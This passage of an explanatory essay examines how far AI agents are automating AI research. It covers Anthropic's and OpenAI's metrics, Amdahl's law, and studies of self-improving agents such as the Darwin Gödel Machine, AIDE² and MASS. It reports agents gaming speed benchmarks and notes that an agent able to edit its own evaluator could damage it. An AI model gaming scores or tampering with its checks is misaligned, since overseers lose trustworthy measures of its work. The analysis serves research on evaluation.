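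Selection may also explain why success falls so slowly as tasks get longer. Under the constant-risk model that Ord tested, an agent that succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks would succeed on 21% of six-hour ones, well below the reported 35%. The risk of failure may decline during a task, but researchers may also delegate long tasks only when they look easy for an agent.

Agents complete more tasks when people help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

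### What Anthropic means by "led"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, classifies the company's work by how much of it AI does. It estimates that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, and describes how Anthropic measured this. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely by itself. "Led" means AL4, at which the AI can do most of a task from a high-level request while people only supervise. None of the work reached AL5, but more than 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

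Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then researched how people and AI carry out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The two models probably share some mistakes, so the second isn't an independent check on the first. If Anthropic rated February and July in the same way, a consistent bias would distort the rise between them less than the levels themselves.

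The share of tasks above a threshold can also rise much faster than the quantity being measured. Suppose Claude goes from doing 70% of the work to 80% on 25 of 100 equally large tasks, which moves them from "collaborates" to "led". The share of tasks that Claude leads rises by 25 percentage points, while its share of all the work rises by 2.5 points.

### Why the unautomated work sets the pace

The 46% and 26% figures don't measure how quickly error falls. Companies could hand agents twice as many tasks while the gains from each experiment shrink by more than half.

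Measures of agent activity don't show how much work gets done either. OpenAI reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of "research output". But the figure measures running time, so an agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing still counts as a full workday.

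Even a success rate translates into a smaller gain in speed than it seems to. Suppose that a task takes a person three hours, that checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and that the person has to do the whole task after a failure. With a 46% success rate, the average human time is

$$0.5 + 0.54 \times 3 = 2.12 \text{ hours}$$

so the person works 1.4 times as fast as without an agent. At March's rate of 23%, the speed-up would have been only 1.07.

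A further limit applies when some steps stay slow. Let $a$ be the share of the original working time that a company automates, and let the automated part become $k$ times as fast. The overall speed-up is then

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which originally described computers with several processors. In a hypothetical research loop, each round takes ten hours. An agent takes over eight hours of the work, writing code, running tests and reading results, and a person spends the other two deciding what to try and reviewing the change. As in the earlier geometric example, a hundredfold reduction in the error takes 458 rounds.

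| Speed of the automated part | Hours per round | Overall speed-up | Share of time spent on human work | Hours for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 | 1 | 20% | 4,580 |
| 10 times faster | 2.8 | 3.6 | 71% | 1,282 |
| 100 times faster | 2.08 | 4.8 | 96% | 953 |
| Instant | 2 | 5 | 100% | 916 |

Automating 80% of the work can make the loop at most five times as fast, even if the automated part takes no time. Most of the available gain comes from making that part ten times faster. After that, saving one of the two human hours would help more than another tenfold speedup. If the company automated 90% of the original work, the loop could become up to ten times as fast.

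The formula applies only if the steps follow one another and the human part doesn't change. A company could hire more reviewers, run several loops in parallel or review less carefully, though less careful review lets through more false keeps. Some of the remaining time may not be human work. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks and says computing power also limits progress.

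Anthropic's estimates show a similar gap between how much work is automated and how much faster research gets. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software. The company thought this had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it was twice as fast.

Estimates differ on how much faster people would have to work to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that employees would have to work about 40 times as fast, and argues that five times would probably be enough. By Amdahl's formula, human work would account for 51% of research time if doubling progress required a 40-fold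 speed-up, and 63% if it required a fivefold one. The formula is cruder than the model behind Redwood Research's guess, but it shows how a modest disagreement about human work's share of research time can produce an eightfold difference in the speed-up required.

### Access to the facts and interest in the result

OpenAI and Anthropic know far more about their own research than any outsider because they can see failed sessions, private code and what researchers did with an agent's work. But they also sell these agents and decide what to measure and publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

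Companies have reasons to report both high and low figures. Reporting a large share of automated work is good advertising, and it also supports Anthropic's call to slow down AI development. But evidence of rapid acceleration can bring a company closer to a limit in its own safety policy, which gives it a reason to prefer low estimates. Unflattering details, such as OpenAI's 25% success rate on code for running models, are therefore easier to trust than Anthropic's judgement that its research was not yet twice as fast.

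METR examined that judgement with access to private data in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's wider assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators share their main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

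Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could ask how long similar teams take to reach the same error on a fixed research task with current agents and with agents from a year earlier. Publishing the ratio of the two times would reveal little about the company's methods, and it would measure speed more directly than the share of work that agents do.

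## Loops in which the agent improves itself

In most of the loops described so far, the agent improves a training script or a model while its own code and weights stay the same. Other loops improve the agent itself. If each change it keeps also makes it better at finding the next one, progress could speed up, whereas in ordinary loops it nearly always slows down. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, although many use the term for any system that edits itself.

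### Testing whether an agent has become a better improver

An agent can get better at its task without getting better at improving itself. For example, a coding agent with a faster search tool may fix more bugs but have no better ideas about how to redesign coding agents. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" for a change that makes the system better at finding later changes as well as better at its task. An agent achieves this if the version it helps to build can make the next improvement of similar size with less work, or a bigger improvement with the same budget.

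Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, recommend testing the claim directly with what they call a swap test:

1. Freeze the original agent and the improved agent.
2. Give each agent a copy of the same program, ideally one that is new to both, and the same budget for improving it.
3. Repeat this with several seeds.
4. Score the resulting programs on held-out data and compare the gains.

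Suppose the program starts with an error of 20%. Given 100 trials each, the original agent lowers it to 16% and the improved agent lowers it to 14%. The improved agent removed 30% of the error instead of 20%, so it is the better improver for at least this program. To show that improvement accelerates, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the advantage keeps growing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that an improver should keep its update code, its own parameters and its memory of how to make changes when it is moved into such a test.

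The score curve of a self-improving run can't replace this test, because the agent and the program it works on change together. In an example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, programs A and B have the same score, but any agent gains 0.1 on average when it starts from A and 0.8 when it starts from B. If the original agent started from A and its successor from B, their average gains would differ by 0.7 even though the agents are equally good. Conversely, a better agent may gain less than its predecessor because the program is now close to its floor.

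The number of kept changes is no better a guide. If 99 proposals all leave the true score unchanged, a loop that keeps every proposal that sets a new best measured score will still keep 4.2 of them on average because of noise.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Much of the current work on agents that edit their own code started with *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each rewrite on coding benchmarks instead.

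The system starts with an archive of one simple coding agent. In each iteration, it picks a parent from the archive. A language model reads the log of one of the parent's failures and proposes a new feature, which the parent adds to its own code. The resulting child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep such agents because a weak version can lead to a strong one later.

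The probability of picking a parent is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma(10(s - 0.5))}{1 + c}$$

where $s$ is its score, $c$ is the number of working children it already has, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An agent that scores 40% and has no children is therefore 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 50% and has four.

Over 80 iterations, or about two weeks, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The underlying language model never changed, so the gains came from the code around it. For example, the agent learned to edit single passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and pick the best. The changes also carried over to new settings.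 The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot. When it and the original agent both used a newer language model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original scored 19.0%.

To test whether self-improvement mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits. That version reached only 39% on SWE-bench. They concluded that agents that get better at coding also get better at modifying themselves, since self-modification is a coding task. But there was only one run of each kind, and the two runs edited different agents along the way, so the comparison doesn't show how well the original and improved agents would edit the same agent.

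In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) reanalysed the public logs and found no sign that better agents made better edits. The average edit raised the score by about one point, and this gain shrank as the run went on. A typical edit fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. The edits also did not reliably fix the failures that had prompted them. Of 145 such edits, 12 fixed the task that prompted them, compared with about 16 expected if the edits had been unrelated to the task.

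Rong He then simulated the runs with edits whose true effect averaged zero but varied as much as in the logs.

| Version | Best score reached | Median in the simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents edit themselves | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Original agent makes all edits | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive, always edit the latest agent | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Selection alone can therefore explain the rise from 20% to 50%. The improvement was still real, because a loop that makes good and bad changes at random and builds on the good ones produces a better agent. However, the simulation took its settings from the same logs, so it shows only that the results can be explained without growing skill at self-improvement. It doesn't rule out that the agent gained such skill.

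Self-editing did raise the share of attempts that produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, the share was 49% when agents edited themselves and 33% when the original agent did the editing. It rose during the run with self-editing and fell without it, probably because the original agent had trouble with code increasingly unlike its own. This advantage can't keep growing, since the share can't exceed 100%.

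Later systems address the question more directly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants perform instead of by their own scores. *Hyperagents* (2026) introduces DGM-H, a version in which the agent can also rewrite the procedure that produces new versions. The paper compares improvers by freezing each one, giving it the same starting agent and allowing it a fixed number of changes. In a new domain, the original Darwin Gödel Machine gained almost nothing on this measure, while DGM-H made large gains. This is better evidence than a rising score that the improver itself has improved, but it doesn't show that the advantage grows from one generation to the next.

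### AIDE² and its ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to an agent that does machine learning research. AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve the code for a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed dollar budget for each. Its grade is the average score of its solutions on data that it never sees. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite if the grade rises.

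In eight days without human help, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The starting version always refined its best solution so far and reread its full history at every step. The final version alternates between five strategies and reads short summaries, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the held-out benchmarks. Shorter prompts can allow more trials on a fixed budget.

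Seven kept rewrites are weak evidence on their own, because a loop with 99 useless proposals would keep seven or more about 11% of the time. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged 4.3, almost exactly what noise alone would produce.

The results on unseen tasks are much stronger. Srikanth and colleagues tested the final version on four benchmarks not used in the selection. It beat the starting version on all four and matched or beat the human-built agent. Some of the largest gains came on a benchmark involving a physics-based weather model, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. The version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so the last two rewrites didn't help everywhere.

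Score gaming also became less common. The agents wrote fast routines for graphics chips, and the researchers checked whether the measured speed-up survived when they used the routines to train real models. The share of cases with gaming fell from 55% for the starting version to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. With only 38 cases, the difference between the final version and the human-built agent is about three cases, which could easily be chance. One possible reason for the fall is that one of the rewrites added a reminder to the agent's prompts that private data determines the score, but the researchers didn't test which rewrite was responsible.

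The agent also found a fault in one task's scoring script that crashed the whole evaluation if a single test case failed. It repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair may account for part of the rise in the grade, and an agent that can edit its evaluator could also damage it.

None of this shows that the new versions are better at improving agents, because the human-built agent wrote every rewrite in the eight-day run. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call the ignition test. Starting from the version at step 47, they had either that version or the human-built agent drive the outer loop for 50 steps, with three runs each. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the self-improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The self-improved agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, but the individual runs varied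 too much to establish a difference. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say that more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

### MASS and self-evaluation

AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine change only the code around a language model. MASS, the method in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also changes the model's weights. It uses a single model as worker, optimizer and judge. The researchers started with Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and ran two cycles.

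Each cycle begins with a search for good workflows, which are written plans that divide a research task among copies of the model and specify what each copy reports back. The model writes a workflow, carries it out, compares the result with the best so far, keeps the better workflow and tries again. It then runs the best workflow for each task 18 times, ranks the results, and trains on the records of the top 15 runs. The training data leaves out the workflow, so the model learns to divide up work without instructions. In one set of 110 tests, the original model delegated work once and the model from the second cycle did so 87 times.

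After two cycles, the score per output token on four public research benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original model's. Score per token can rise because the answers get better or shorter. On DSBench, a data-science benchmark, the score rose only from 0.473 to 0.482, so output must have shrunk by at least 15% for score per token to reach 1.2 times the original. On MLR-Bench, which tests open-ended machine learning research, the score rose from 1.58 to 2.40. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%.

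A model that judges its own work may simply reward its own habits. Lee and colleagues checked for this using two stronger models from outside the loop, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On three tasks not in the training data, these judges preferred the first-cycle model's work to the original's in 53.9% of comparisons, and the second-cycle model's in 69.9%. The model's own judgments agreed with those of the stronger models 73% of the time at the start, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two.

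This agreement is good evidence that the model didn't drift towards a private standard, but the verdicts could still be wrong, because language models can share errors, such as a preference for long and confident reports. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if the outside judge has a fraction $\lambda$ of the inside judge's bias, the measured gain is too high on average by $\lambda$ times the increase in that bias. For example, if the loop finds work that the inside judge overrates by an extra 10 points, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, 5 points of the measured gain are false. Estimating $\lambda$ requires a judge with unrelated errors, such as a test that runs the code or a panel of experts.

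Lee and colleagues also ran something close to a swap test. They had the original model carry out workflows written by either itself or the first-cycle model, and the outside judges preferred the results of the first-cycle model's workflows 64% of the time. This suggests that training made the model a better improver. However, it had trained on most of the 12 tasks. The first-cycle model had also carried out and judged the workflows during its search, so it may have written better ones because it got better feedback. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly notes that MASS's two-cycle results combine changes in all three roles.

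The gain was larger in the second cycle than in the first. The outside judges preferred the first-cycle model to the original in 53.9% of comparisons, and the second-cycle model to the first-cycle model in 60.8%. Two cycles and three test tasks are far too few to show that the gains are accelerating.

### The wider record

Few studies test the stricter claim that a system's improvement procedure has itself become better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, and 26 of them made this claim. Of those 26, 23 made some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same start with the same budget. Among the 90 studies that describe their own system as recursively self-improving, 60% tested it on tasks they hadn't used for selection, and 22% evaluated at least two reruns of the whole loop. An AI assistant did the first round of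 classification, but a human coder independently checked a sample and found the same pattern.

Two 2026 surveys, both titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reach similar conclusions from a broader literature. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) mapped 1,250 papers and distinguished bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the standard it improves against. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind, which is already common in industry.

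Chen, Wang and Qu find that the strength of demonstrated improvement depends on the evaluator. Proof checkers are the most reliable, followed by software tests, learned judges and the model's own confidence. They present this ranking as a pattern, not a measured law. In one experiment they cite, models criticised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single outside check restarted progress.

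Of the published systems described, A-Evolve-Training is the most autonomous. It ran the entire post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks and scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. When the system detected that its internal score kept rising but its leaderboard results did not, it changed how it searched. People still set its goal and the range of options it could try.

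In the other survey, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that some systems have improved how they produce later updates "in limited settings", but that existing studies don't establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### A simple model of growth

Let $A$ be a system's ability, and suppose that it improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^b$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $b$ measures how strongly ability feeds back into the rate of improvement. When ability doubles, the rate becomes $2^b$ times as high. But the next doubling also requires twice as large an increase, so it takes $2^{1-b}$ times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

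| $b$ | Type of growth | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A power of time | 23 years | 75 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | Faster than exponential | 16 days | 3.3 years |

If $b$ is below 1, ability keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. If $b$ is 1, all doublings take equally long. If $b$ is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, 3.4 years in this example. No real system can double infinitely many times, so the model must break down before then.

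If ability is the reciprocal of the excess error, the same equation describes a falling error and is equivalent to the earlier equation for diminishing returns, with $b = 1 - a$. The excess error falls geometrically when $b = 1$ and as a power law when $b$ is below 1. When $b$ is above 1, it would reach zero in a finite time even if it could change by arbitrarily small amounts.

Two opposing effects determine $b$. Suppose an agent with twice the ability does $2^p$ times as much research per day, while each further percentage gain takes $2^q$ times as much research. Then

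$$b = 1 + p - q$$

so the doublings get faster only if $p$ is larger than $q$.

### The cases for acceleration and for diminishing returns

People who expect acceleration accept that research gets harder. Srikanth and colleagues argue that conventional research needs ever more human effort because it improves products without making research itself more efficient. An agent that improves its own research could offset this, and if it also became better at driving the loop than its predecessor, returns could accelerate instead of diminishing. *From Grind to Grasp* argues more broadly that progress can speed up even while each step takes more work, as long as the work done per day grows faster than the work per step. For example, more agents can work in parallel and share their results so that others don't have to repeat them.

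Chen, Wang and Qu set out the sceptical position. Systems that train only on their own output tend to degrade. Even with outside feedback, computing power may limit how fast they improve, since a cleverer agent still has to wait for its experiments. Current systems also lack the ability that would matter most, choosing which problems are worth solving.

The dispute over computing power is partly empirical. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a study by Whitfill and Wu, who used data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace computing power. In one version of their analysis, they found that it can, which would allow better software alone to accelerate research. In another, which accounted for the growing size of leading experiments, they found that the two have to grow together. In that case, better agents with a fixed supply of chips would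 soon stop speeding up research, and $p$ would fall towards zero.

The evidence that $q$ is positive is stronger than the evidence that $p$ is large. Gains per trial shrink in almost every long run, including those whose agent never changes. For $p$, MASS gave a modest positive result, DGM-H made gains in a new domain, AIDE² was inconclusive, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs show no sign that better agents made better edits. These results suggest that $b$ is below 1 for loops that edit only the code around a fixed model. They are much weaker evidence about systems that train their own successors, because MASS completed only two cycles.

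### What it would take to measure b

None of these studies reports a value for $b$. Measuring it would first require a scale on which doubling is meaningful. A benchmark score of 60% can't double, and scores rise more slowly as they approach 100% even if the agent keeps getting better. A better measure would be the budget an agent needs to reach a fixed result on a new task. An agent that needs half the budget would then have twice the ability.

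The measurements would also have to cover a wide range of ability. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the rates of improvement at abilities $A_1$ and $A_2$, then

$$b = \frac{\ln(v_2/v_1)}{\ln(A_2/A_1)}$$

If ability has risen by only 10%, a 10% error in the ratio of the rates changes the estimate of $b$ by 1, enough to turn 0.5 into 1.5. The same error changes the estimate by less than 0.05 if ability has risen eightfold. AIDE²'s grade rose by 11% in its main run, which is close to the first case.

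Computing power, the underlying language model and human help would all have to stay constant, because adding chips halfway through would look like a higher $b$. A long enough run under these conditions would measure $b$, and repeating it would show how much $b$ varies. Explaining its value would take two further experiments. Swap tests over several generations would measure $p$, and giving one frozen agent a series of increasingly good programs to improve would measure $q$.
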